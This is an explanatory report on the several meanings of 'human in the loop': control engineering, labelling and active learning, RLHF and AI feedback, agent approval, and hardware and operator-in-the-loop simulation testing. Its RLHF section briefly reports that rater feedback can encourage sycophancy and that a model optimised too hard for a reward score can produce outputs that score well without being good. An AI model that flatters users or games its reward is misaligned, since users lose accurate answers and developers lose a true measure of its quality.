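# The meanings of "human in the loop" in machine learning, testing and operations

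## Where the phrase comes from and which loops it names

"Human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a person who is a working part of a system. People who test vehicles and weapons in simulators also use the phrase, as do machine learning researchers. Companies and policymakers now use it to assure the public that people keep control of artificial intelligence. These groups mean different things by it, and readers often can't tell from a sentence which meaning the writer intended.

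An insurer might tell its customers, "Our system keeps a human in the loop," about software that reads claims and decides whether to pay them. That could mean that the insurer's clerks marked several thousand old claims as valid or invalid and the software learned from their marks. It could mean that experienced claims handlers worked through a batch of invented claims with the software before its launch, while the designers watched for trouble. Or it could mean that a claims handler must agree to each refusal before it goes out. The insurer might do all three, but doing one is no evidence that it does another. A customer with a refused claim would want to know whether a person had to look at it, and only the third practice requires that.

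Training is the stage at which an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a machine-learning model, in response to examples or feedback, until the model's outputs improve. Deployment is the release of the system to handle real cases, and engineers call the period in which it handles them runtime. The clerks helped with training, and the handlers with the invented claims helped with testing. Only the handler who must agree to a refusal acts at runtime.

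### What makes a loop

A household thermostat illustrates the "loop" in the phrase. Suppose the owner sets it to 20 degrees and a sensor measures the room at 18. The thermostat subtracts one figure from the other and, because there is a difference, switches the boiler on. The room warms, which changes the next measurement, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the boiler off. Engineers call this a closed loop because the effect of each output returns to the device as its next input. A boiler on a timer, which burns from six to eight whatever the weather, runs in an open loop. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a NASA-sponsored tutorial, gives the furnace and its set point as an example of a fixed target. In the general case it describes, the controller works to reduce the error between a desired input i(t) and the system response r(t), where e(t) = i(t) − r(t).

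If a person watching a thermometer replaces the thermostat and works the boiler switch, the loop is still closed, but it now runs through that person. They read the temperature, and their use of the switch changes the next reading. "Human in the loop" literally describes this arrangement. The person is indispensable, since without them nothing regulates the room, but they need not be in charge of anything. Someone with orders to keep the temperature at 20 degrees is doing the thermostat's job and has almost no discretion.

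A loop is a process whose output changes its next input, and the insurer's sentence could refer to any of three. In the learning loop, a model produces an output, a person corrects or rates it, and that feedback changes the model that will produce the next output. In the simulation loop, an operator (or a real device, with no person present) responds to a simulated world, and a computer works out the consequences and presents the next situation. A pilot who crashes in this loop is unharmed because the crash is simulated. In the action loop, a deployed system observes something, decides, and acts on the real world, which then supplies its next observation.

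Much of the current writing on action loops concerns agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and act through tools such as email, payments or code. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. *Loop Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a single agent loop of this kind from the larger structure in which a schedule or an event starts the agent repeatedly, with a stop condition that a machine can check. These loops can run without a person. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public corpus of such loops and found human approval in 36 percent of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive or financial, touched a live system or reached the outside world. Even writers discussing the same kind of loop can disagree about the person's role. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* defines a human in the loop strictly,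 as a person who approves every consequential action before it runs. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which person and machine share one control loop and both sense, decide and act, and it argues against reducing the human to a "static checkpoint".

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that most deployed decision systems have no action loop. In a robot, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out to actuators, so the path returns to where it began. A decision system draws its data from many places, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to return to them. They accept that the learning process is a real loop, because it repeats and each round changes the next, but add that nobody designed it to provide oversight. Their objection fits the insurer well, because a refusal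 goes to the customer and stops there unless the customer appeals. It fits agents much less well, since almost everything an agent does changes what it will observe next. Where no return path exists, "in the loop" can only mean that a person is involved at some point in the process, and it is fair to ask which point.

### An operator as simple as an amplifier

The phrase was first used about control systems, which have actual feedback loops, and especially about the precision and stability of missile fire control. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the first distinct printed use to a 1958 progress report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, in connection with target tracking. Anderson and Fort think engineers had probably been saying it, or something close to it, since the 1940s. Bekey likewise dates research on human tracking to the Second World War, when it dealt with tank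 turrets and anti-aircraft guns.

Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, started from evidence that an operator's responses become more precise and less variable as the task gets simpler, at least over short periods. They concluded that designers should arrange the machinery so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier", with the equipment doing anything more demanding. An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed factor, so if the error on the display doubles, the movement of the hand doubles. In passages that Anderson and Fort quote, they grant that an operator will adjust to almost any control system, however inadequate, and call this a boon to the designer. But this adaptability also bothered them, because it means that an equation describing the operator in one control loop is invalid for another.

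Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, gives an equation that shows how far a real operator departs from the amplifier. Smith wrote the volume for NASA under the title "Man in the Loop". For a person who watches an error on a display and tries to cancel it, the usual approximation is, with the lettering simplified:

Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jωA) / [(1 + jωS)(1 + jωM)]

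Y relates the operator's output to the error on the display when that error fluctuates at frequency ω, and j is the square root of −1. K is the gain, the amplifier's fixed factor, so Birmingham and Taylor's ideal operator would be Y = K. The remaining terms describe the human operator. τ is a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and M is a muscular lag, which engineers commonly took to be 0.1 seconds. A is anticipation, which ranges up to about 2.5 seconds, and S is a smoothing of the response, which can reach 20. When the machine changes, operators adjust their gain, anticipation and smoothing without conscious effort. According to Smith, this may take 15 to 30 seconds, which can be too long in an emergency.

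Although the phrase is now used to reassure, adding a person to a loop could make it less stable because of the reaction delay, and the designer had to compensate. A late correction can push the system further off target, and the next late correction further still, until an aircraft begins to swing. Bekey describes these "pilot-induced oscillations" and notes that in some cases the remedy is for the pilot to stop trying to control the aircraft. Engineers of the time also spoke of people who monitor a system for safety, but Anderson and Fort make clear that Birmingham and Taylor treated monitoring as a separate matter and used "human in the loop" to mean a person acting as a component of the loop.

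### How the meanings spread

Anderson and Fort's table lists about ten meanings for "human in the loop" alone. Several are variants of the component idea, and this report reduces the list to five.

| What the person is | Earliest publication found | Loop in question |
|---|---|---|
| A component of a control system, to be simplified and, where possible, replaced | 1954 | Action |
| A participant who acts in real time in a simulation | 1988 | Simulation |
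| Someone who trains an algorithm | 1993 | Learning |
| Someone involved in any way at all | 1993 | None in particular |
| Someone able to intervene in every decision cycle | 2019 | Action |

The last row comes from a European Commission expert group on AI. The row above it gives the broad sense, which has since grown broader. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance, so it covers most employees of a technology company. Earlier meanings stayed in use alongside later ones. Anderson and Fort found different meanings in use at about the same time and almost no author who disputed anyone else's use, which suggests that each field adopted the phrase without much regard to how the others used it.

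The dates come from Anderson and Fort's manual search for combinations such as "in the loop" and "the loop", mostly in the Internet Archive but also in Google Scholar. Such a search can show that a meaning was in print by a given year, but not that it was absent before then or how common it was. Anderson and Fort write of the first uses that they "were able to find" and call their survey of meanings limited.

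Smith's 1967 volume describes, under the heading of man in the loop, the testing of control systems with human subjects in a simulated vehicle. This is the simulation sense, 21 years before the date in the table. Smith also writes that a man who is present has, by convention, "command authority" over the system, and that command requires enough information to exercise judgement and the means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. This is close to the meaning that the table dates to 2019. The older wording may partly explain the later dates in the table, though Anderson and Fort do cite Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, who in 1963 counted "man out of the loop" among the catchphrases already in circulation. Each meaning had appeared by the year given in the table, but may be older.

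The roles of Smith's pilot may also explain why one phrase served for so long. The same man stabilised the vehicle, sat in the simulator when engineers tested the design, and held command in flight, so people who spoke of the man in the loop rarely needed to specify which role they meant. In an AI company, different people usually fill these roles. The person who labels the data may work for a contractor on another continent and never meet the person, if any, who approves the system's actions.

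### Being kept in the loop

Most people who read that a system has a human in the loop have never heard of control theory, but they know what it means to be kept in the loop at work. *Meaning of 'In the loop'*, a page on UsingEnglish.com, defines the idiom as being "fully informed". Green's Dictionary of Slang, under *loop*, quotes the columnist William Safire on the White House, where the people in the loop were those privileged enough to receive copies of memoranda. Wilson and colleagues conclude that someone in this kind of loop sees information, usually as one of several recipients, but isn't normally expected to act on it. The word "loop" here suggests a circle of people, and nothing has to return to where it started.

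The idiom is slightly less passive than that account suggests. Dictionary.com, in its entry *in the loop*, dates the expression to the 1970s and defines it as "provided with information and included in a decision-making process". An early newspaper quotation in Green's Dictionary of Slang describes "out of the loop" as computer language for being outside the decision-making process, so the everyday phrase may have come from engineering. But Dictionary.com's recent examples from the press are nearly all about information. One advises patients to keep their doctors and pharmacies in the loop about their medication. Another describes a husband who kept his wife in the loop as he decided what to do with his own assets, but doesn't imply that she could have stopped him.

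This is why the everyday sense affects how people understand the technical ones. It suggests inclusion and courtesy in arrangements that may involve neither, and it makes the phrase easy to satisfy. The insurer's clerks, who labelled old claims, were in the loop as machine-learning researchers use the phrase, but not in the everyday sense, since they may never learn what the software did with new claims. The reverse is true of a manager who receives a weekly list of refused claims, who is in the loop in the everyday sense even though every refusal on the list has already gone out. Even reference works now mix the two kinds of meaning. Another version of Dictionary.com's entry *in the loop* illustrates the idiom with a BBC sentence about "humans in the loop" who would check the work of an AI tool called Consult, a few lines below a definition about keeping a new board member informed.

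## In machine learning: people who supply labels and feedback

To a machine-learning researcher, the insurer's clerks who marked old claims as valid or invalid are the humans in the loop. A person in this sense supplies something for a model to learn from, and the researcher wants to know how accurate the model becomes and what the person's time costs. In *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) say the aim is to "train an accurate prediction model with minimum cost" by drawing on human knowledge. This aim doesn't cover what the finished model may do or whether anyone can stop it.

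Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, define a human-in-the-loop system as one in which the AI makes the decision and people guide it towards better ones. If a physician prescribes steroids and software warns that the patient has diabetes, the physician still decides, so the paper calls this "AI-in-the-loop". Its examples don't always fit the definition, since it classes fraud detection as human-in-the-loop although people there confirm what the AI has flagged. But the core of the definition is clear, and it is nearly the opposite of how many people outside the field understand the phrase, which they take as an assurance that a person is in control.

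### Labelling

A label is the answer someone has given for an example, whether or not it is correct. For instance, a clerk reads an old claim and marks it invalid. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its output on that claim comes closer to the clerk's mark. After thousands of such adjustments, the model can sort claims that no clerk has read. Researchers call this supervised learning, and the labels are the only supervision.

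Labels can be expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking up speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking up each speech sound can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for a minute of audio. Labels for biomedical texts often require biologists with doctorates. Other labels are free to the developer. For example, people who mark an email as spam supply a label, so they are humans in the loop in this sense, though they probably don't know it.

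Labelling alone doesn't make a loop. If the clerks label their claims once and the engineers train the model once, nothing comes back to the clerks. Wu and colleagues describe closing the loop by selecting the examples that the model can't handle, having a person label them, training the model on them, and repeating the process.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotation projects often assume that each example has a single true answer, although competent people can plausibly disagree. Two experienced clerks might differ over whether a burst pipe counts as neglect. If the insurer keeps only one label per claim, the model learns one clerk's opinion as if it were fact.

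### Active learning

In active learning, the program chooses which examples a person labels. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, illustrated the need for this with a case in which one news story in a thousand belongs to the category of interest and the budget allows 500 labels. About 61 percent of the time, a random 500 will contain no member of the category, and the model will have no examples of it to learn from. Their method starts with a rough classifier and applies it to every unlabelled text. A "teacher" labels the few texts about which the classifier is least certain, and the program trains a new classifier on everything labelled so far. The cycle repeats for as long as the teacher is willing to continue. Choosing texts in this way is called uncertainty sampling.

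Entropy is a common measure of that uncertainty. For an example x, with possible labels y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

H(x) = −Σ P(yᵢ | x) · log₂ P(yᵢ | x)

where P(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the current model gives to each label. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits. With two labels, entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one of them and 1 when it gives them equal chances. A spam filter might have three new messages to consider:

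| Message | Probability of spam | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.52 | 1.00 |

For message B the sum is 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 2.32, or about 0.72. Message C has the highest entropy, so it goes to the person, while A and B stay unlabelled. With only two labels, as Settles notes, the formula always picks the message whose probability is nearest to 0.5, so it improves on that simpler rule only when there are three or more labels. After the person answers, the program retrains the model, the probabilities of all the remaining messages shift, and a different one may then have the highest entropy. This is a closed loop in the full sense, because each answer affects which message the person sees next.

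In one of Settles's examples, a program had to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 further labels, its accuracy was 0.810 with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random sampling. Lewis and Gale report reaching the same effectiveness with up to 500 times fewer labels, but on categories so rare that random sampling was bound to do badly.

Because the method selects messages with high entropy, people don't see the ones that the model gets confidently wrong. A fraudulent message that the filter scores at 0.03 has the same low entropy as message A, so nobody will see it, although a person would want to catch that mistake. Settles also notes that the most uncertain example may be an oddity whose label teaches the model little about anything else.

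Lewis and Gale ran their experiment without a human teacher. They trained classifiers to sort headlines from a pool of 319,463 from the Associated Press newswire, and each run used 999 labels, three at the start and then four in each of 249 rounds. They took the label for each selected headline from a keyword that the news agency had already attached to the story. This was sensible because they wanted to compare ways of choosing examples, and it shows that the method needs little from a human apart from an answer. Settles calls the source of answers an "oracle", which can be a human annotator or something else. In another study that he describes, a laboratory robot tested whether yeast mutants would grow in various mixtures of chemicals, and the label was whether the yeast grew.

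When the oracle is a person, the questions must at least make sense to people. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a program generated images of handwritten characters and sent them to people to label. Many of the images were hybrids of several characters and contained no recognisable one, so people could not label them sensibly.

Current practice looks much like the textbook version. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language processing, conducted in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 138 who had ever run short of labelled data, 94 percent agreed that it was still a limiting factor, and only 30 percent thought that AI-generated training data was a viable solution for their own tasks. Respondents also described 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators. Uncertainty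 sampling was the dominant method, and 39 percent of the projects stopped when the budget ran out. The wait between rounds of labelling ranged from under a minute to a week, so a person "in the loop" may go days without being asked for a label. The percentages are probably biased towards active learning, since Romberg and colleagues emailed the survey to 601 people who had published on the subject.

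### Interactive learning

In active learning, the program chooses the questions and the person can only answer them. Interactive machine learning gives the person more control. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts it with the usual way of building a model, in which specialists collect the data and choose what the model takes into account, while people who know the subject have limited involvement. With interactive learning, a claims handler might correct one decision, see at once how the software re-sorts the remaining claims, notice that it now treats every claim from a certain postcode as suspect, and correct that too. The paper calls this a "tight coupling" of system and user.

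Researchers also use the term "machine teaching" for an approach in which an expert breaks the problem into parts and decides what the model should learn about each. So the person's control over the learning can range from almost none to nearly all of it. But controlling the learning doesn't give the person control over what the model does afterwards. For example, a claims handler may teach the software everything it learns about flood damage and still have no say when it refuses a flood claim.

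In practice, though, the teacher is often also the user. Natarajan and colleagues regard interactive learning as a move towards systems centred on a person, and here the training sense of "human in the loop" comes closest to what the public has in mind. If the handler who corrects the software also reads its suggestions and settles the claims, one person both trains the model and decides. The handler's authority to decide comes from the job, however, and would disappear if the insurer let the software settle claims by itself.

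### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some tasks, such as writing a letter to explain a refused claim, have no single right answer for a clerk to mark. A person who couldn't write the best letter may still recognise which of two is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train systems from such judgements. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a letter has no score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces one by training a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

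The reward model gives each output a number r. For two letters, A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference counts.

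A person then makes the actual choice, and the training program calculates a loss, a penalty for having given that choice too low a probability:

loss = −ln P(the output that the person chose)

If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If they chose B, to which the reward model assigned a probability of 27 percent, the loss is about 1.31. The program adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random, which would lower the 73 percent to 71.

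Once the reward model is ready, the rest of the training can proceed without people. The language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This makes the method practical because it needs little human feedback. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. It also means that people directly review very little of the behaviour that the training rewards or discourages.

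*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that brought RLHF to chatbots. The researchers started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued text fluently but often failed to do what a user wanted. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 further prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It included a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation model, because a model optimized too hard for a score can produce outputs that score well without being good.

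They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time (±3 points) on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of these contractors had also supplied training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the personal tastes of the people who supplied its training data.

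It is less clear whose preferences these were. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so roughly a quarter of comparisons offered no common view to learn. They were also guessing what customers they had never met would want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values in general.

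Christiano and colleagues had found that feedback needs to be a loop, with people making new comparisons as training goes on. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a system learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. As a system improves, it gets into situations that the early comparisons never covered, and someone has to judge those too. Ouyang and colleagues write that their cycle of comparing and retraining can repeat continuously, but they repeated it very few times for InstructGPT. Most of their comparisons were of outputs from the imitation models, before any reinforcement learning.

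Christiano and colleagues call the person who makes these comparisons a "human overseer", though the job was more limited than the term suggests. In the main experiments, contractors were given a task description of a sentence or two, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two each, and took three to five seconds to pick one. They oversaw training in the sense that they told a simulated robot or game player what counted as good, but they couldn't halt it or overrule a particular move.

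### When an AI gives the feedback

The preference formula does not require the choice to come from a person. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues often used a program that made each choice using the game's true score, and the contractors usually did slightly worse than this "synthetic oracle". Another AI model can also make the choices, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, the best-known variety, people write principles and an AI model judges outputs against them. Where software can verify an answer, as with a sum that has a known result or a program that must pass tests, the check can supply the reward without a human or AI judge.

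It is hard to establish how the leading companies now divide the work between people and machines. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, that one major provider uses Constitutional AI, and that providers disclose little about the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that the later stages of training have moved well beyond human feedback alone and often include synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, but it still gives human feedback a "central role". Both accounts are researchers' summaries of common practice, without measurements, and companies disclose too little for a reliable estimate of people's share of the work. The two papers agree that people remain important but no longer do all of the judging.

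Cost is one reason for the change. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes AI feedback as easier to collect and much cheaper than human feedback, but suggests that some human judgements may still be needed, if only to find out whether a model matches human values. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias by comparing two probabilities for each prompt and pair of answers: the probability g that a person would prefer the first answer, and the probability g̃ that the AI judge would. The feedback is biased wherever the two differ. Suppose people would choose the shorter of two letters 60 percent of the time and the AI judge only 30 percent. A million more verdicts from that judge would only make the estimate of 30 percent more exact, so finding the gap requires asking people.

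Many projects therefore mix the two. *Large Language Model Hacking*, a 2025 paper on text annotation, compares ways of choosing which texts people should label when a language model labels the rest. One way is to give people the texts for which the model's reported confidence is lowest. In the spam example, a person would again get message C, but the model would now label A and B, which were left unlabelled before. The blind spot would matter more, because a confident mistake would enter the data as if it were correct. Choosing some texts at random gives people a chance to catch such mistakes.

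"We train our models with a human in the loop" is a weaker claim than it was in 2022, because it could now mean either that people compared tens of thousands of answers or that they wrote a set of principles and checked a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. Writing the principles may well influence the model more than any number of comparisons, but it doesn't involve responding to the model's outputs, which is what put labellers in the loop.

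### How far a label reaches

The training sense arguably describes the more powerful human role. Someone who approves or rejects a single output affects only that output, while feedback during training affects every output the model later produces, including those that appear too quickly or in too great a number for anyone to review. If better labels cut the insurer's wrongful refusals from 6 percent of decisions to 4, then 100,000 decisions will contain 2,000 fewer wrongful refusals, even if nobody reviews them. Results from InstructGPT, which was trained on the preferences of about 40 people, support this argument. More than 96 percent of its training data was in English, and very little of it concerned computer code. The model could still sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, so those people's preferences influenced how it handled tasks they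 had rarely worked on.

Raters' mistakes can spread just as widely. *Who's in Charge?* notes that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, because raters may reward it. It adds that most preference data records what people like in the short term, which may not be what serves them in the long term. A group of raters who are susceptible to flattery can produce a model that flatters everyone, whereas a reviewer with the same weakness affects only the answers they review.

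A label can influence many of a model's outputs, but it can't determine any particular one. By the time a model is in use, the labeller's contribution is a small change in a very large set of parameters, mixed with the changes from everyone else's labels, and it makes some outputs more likely and others less so. InstructGPT's contractors still preferred GPT-3's output about 15 percent of the time, even after InstructGPT was trained on preferences like theirs, and they had no means of stepping in when it gave a customer the worse answer. Someone who marks an email as spam is present while the filter is running, but the message has already arrived, so the mark can only affect later ones. The roles of labeller and reviewer can overlap, as when a reviewer's corrections at runtime are used in the next round of training, but the review stops the bad output and the training data is a by-product.

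In the training sense, the system may check the people, which reverses the usual arrangement. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people may give a learning system bad advice out of bias or malice, and conclude that the system has to estimate each person's credibility. The 10 percent allowance for careless raters is a simple version of this. An insurer's training program might likewise give less weight to a clerk who often disagrees with the others, and the clerk might never find out. A claims handler who must approve each refusal can also be wrong, but the software can't discount the handler's "no" and send the refusal letter anyway.

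## In simulation and testing: real devices or real operators in a simulated world

When test engineers put something "in the loop", they usually connect the real thing to a simulation of its surroundings. The insurer's claims handlers who worked through invented claims before the launch were in the loop in this sense, and so is a pilot in a flight simulator. But the real thing is often a piece of equipment, and the test may then involve no person.

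Engineers run hardware-in-the-loop tests to find out whether a device works, and human-in-the-loop simulations to train people or to find out how well people cope with a proposed design. Both methods place a real device or person in a simulated world, and both can be abbreviated HITL.

### One cycle of a brake test

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) keeps a vehicle's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard on a slippery road. Its electronic control unit, a small computer, measures the speed of each wheel and briefly eases the brake on any wheel that is slowing too fast. Engineers could test the unit by driving on ice, but *Development of Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator and Vehicle Dynamic Model for Testing ABS* (2003) points out that road tests are often slow, expensive and impossible to reproduce.

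Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2003), in *Development of ABS ECU for a Bus*, describe an alternative. Their control unit was real, and so were the valves and the air brakes. The rest of the bus, its tyres and the road existed only as equations in a computer. One cycle of the test went as follows:

1. The driver presses the brake pedal, air flows into the brake chamber at each wheel, and sensors measure the pressures.
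2. The simulator reads the pressures and calculates how the bus and its wheels would respond on the chosen road.
3. A signal generator turns the four calculated wheel speeds into the voltages that real wheel sensors would produce.
4. The control unit reads the voltages, estimates the speed of the bus and works out how much each wheel is slipping.
5. The control unit adjusts the valves, which changes the pressure in the brake chambers, and the simulator reads the new pressures.

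Slip in step 4 is the gap between the speed of the vehicle, v, and the speed of the wheel's rim, w, as a fraction of the vehicle's speed:

slip = (v − w) / v

A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel has a slip of 1. If the bus is travelling at 20 metres per second and the rim at 16, the slip is 0.2.

The simulation has to supply everything the control unit would receive on the road. Májer, Fodor and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety-Critical Brake System Testing with Vector SIL over Complex Vector HIL*, write that the software should run as it would in a real vehicle, so their simulation also imitates messages from the engine, airbag and transmission controls. The signals must also be consistent with one another. In a left turn, for example, the right-hand wheels should turn faster because they travel further. This is why Schütte and Wältermann (2005), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop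 Testing of Vehicle Dynamics Controllers*, say that closing the loop requires a model of the complete vehicle, even to test only the brakes.

Lee and colleagues simulated stops from 75 km/h on a slippery road and on a road slippery on only one side. They then fitted the control unit to a real bus, and a test driver braked from 50 km/h on wet basalt. They concluded that the wheels seemed to behave the same way on the rig and on the road. The check is rough because the starting speeds differed and they report no numerical measure of the match.

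### Why the simulator must keep real time

The control unit has its own clock, which keeps running while the simulator calculates. Suppose the unit reads the wheel speeds every 10 milliseconds and the simulator recalculates the vehicle's motion in steps of 1 millisecond, the intervals Májer and colleagues use in their brake software tests. If the simulator needs 0.6 milliseconds to calculate a step, it waits for the remaining 0.4 and stays on time. If it needs 2 milliseconds, the simulated world runs at half speed.

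Now suppose that a wheel is about to lock, and its rim loses 0.3 metres per second every 10 milliseconds. The control unit would receive these speeds:

| Time on the control unit's clock | Wheel speed if the simulator is on time (m/s) | Wheel speed if it runs at half speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| 10 ms | 17.70 | 17.85 |
| 20 ms | 17.40 | 17.70 |
| 30 ms | 17.10 | 17.55 |

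The unit would calculate a deceleration of 30 metres per second squared from the middle column but only 15 from the last. It might therefore ease the brake too late and fail a test it should have passed. The delay could also make bad equipment look good, because a valve that takes 20 milliseconds to open would use up only 10 milliseconds of simulated time, giving the wheel less time to lock than on a real road.

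For this reason, *Hardware-In-the-Loop for Connected Automated Vehicles Testing in Real Traffic* (2019) first made sure that its simulators could run in real time, so that the rig's delays would match those in the real world. The device has to keep up as well. In *Adaptive Tube-based Nonlinear MPC for Ecological Autonomous Cruise Control* (2018), a prototype control unit took between 400 and 700 microseconds to calculate each response, after the designers had limited the number of iterations. A trial on a fast desktop computer couldn't have shown how long the control unit would take.

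Hardware tests and human simulations both have to run in real time. The US Army Modeling and Simulation Office's *Modeling & Simulation Glossary* gives both as examples of "constrained simulation" because simulated time has to keep a fixed relationship to wall-clock time. If everything in the test is software, a computer can spend all night simulating ten seconds of braking, but valves and pilots respond at their own speed.

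### From a design on a computer to a real vehicle

Hardware-in-the-loop testing comes late in a sequence that starts with no real parts. Engineers first put a model in the loop, so the phrase "in the loop" is used even more loosely here.

| Test | What plays the part of the control unit | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A mathematical design, run on an ordinary computer | Whether the control method works in principle |
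| Software in the loop | The program code, run on an ordinary computer | Mistakes made in turning the design into code |
| Processor in the loop | The same code, run on the type of processor that the product will use | Differences in arithmetic, memory use or speed |
| Hardware in the loop | The actual unit, with real electrical connections | Faults in timing, signals and connected equipment |

All four tests simulate at least part of the vehicle, and real vehicles come afterwards. Companies don't always follow these steps exactly. Tristano, Lenzo and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-in-the-loop real-time implementation of a vehicle stability control*, first ran their control system and a simulated electric car on separate software, at whatever speed the computer could manage. They then ran both in real time on one machine. Finally, they moved the control system to its own hardware and kept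 the simulated car on the original machine. They planned to use a full-scale vehicle next.

Earlier tests are cheaper, so engineers have a reason to test as much as possible before they need the hardware. Májer and colleagues note that a rig costs much less than vehicle testing, but only a few engineers can use it at a time, whereas each of them can run a software test at their own desk. They ran the same ABS test on the hardware and in software and found similar patterns, with peaks of 100 and about 98 units respectively. They take this as support for software tests as a cheaper alternative, but the evidence is fairly weak because it covers only one kind of manoeuvre and most of the team worked for the company that makes the brakes.

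A rig is particularly useful for testing faults that engineers would not want to cause on a road. *The Executable Digital Twin* (2022) describes tests of an electric car with a motor in each wheel. If one motor fails, the others must compensate, or the car may swerve. The engineers put one real motor on a test bench and simulated the other three and the rest of the car, to find out what would happen after a short circuit, a loss of communication or a reversal of a motor's torque. Engineers have even less opportunity to experiment with a finished satellite. In *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control* (2025), Sakal, Nehma and colleagues moved from software tests to real motors of the kind that turn a satellite, and proposed ways to make them fail on purpose.

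Real equipment can also expose problems that arise only when two devices work together. In *Electro-Hydraulic Brake-by-Wire and Off-the-Shelf ABS Integration*, Milivinti, Gimondi and colleagues (2026) connected an electronically controlled racing brake to a standard ABS unit and simulated the wheels. Their original brake control method performed poorly whenever the ABS was active, because the ABS changed how the system behaved. They added a separate control mode for those moments, which kept the system stable in further tests.

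The simulated part still limits what a rig can show. According to *Modeling Brake Torque Hysteresis for Chassis Controls Hardware In the Loop Simulation* (2026), carmakers are increasingly moving tests from vehicles to rigs, but the rigs still use a fairly simple model of how brake pressure turns into braking torque. In a real brake, the same pressure can produce different torques depending on whether it is rising or falling. If the model leaves this out, the control unit may pass the test with a simulated brake that behaves differently from a real one.

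### A person at the controls

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, an operator takes the place of the device. A pilot in a mock cockpit pulls back on the stick, the simulator calculates how the aircraft would respond, and the instruments and the view change to match.

The AMSO glossary defines human-in-the-loop as "A model that requires human interaction." The "model" is the simulation, which needs someone to fly the aircraft or direct the traffic. Readers who know the word from machine learning could easily take it to mean an AI model that may not act without human approval, and some AI glossaries have borrowed the definition. The version on AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, is even easier to misread because it says the model "requires human interaction during runtime". "Runtime" here means while the simulation is running, not after a system has been deployed. AcqNotes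 gives flight, driving and marine simulators as examples, as well as some video games.

The operator is often a trainee. The Association for Computing Machinery's simulation group (ACM SIGSIM) also calls the practice "Simulation-based Training" in *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*. Here the trainee learns from the simulation, which may not change at all, whereas in the previous section the system learned from people. The phrase "humans in the loop during training" could therefore refer to training either the system or the people.

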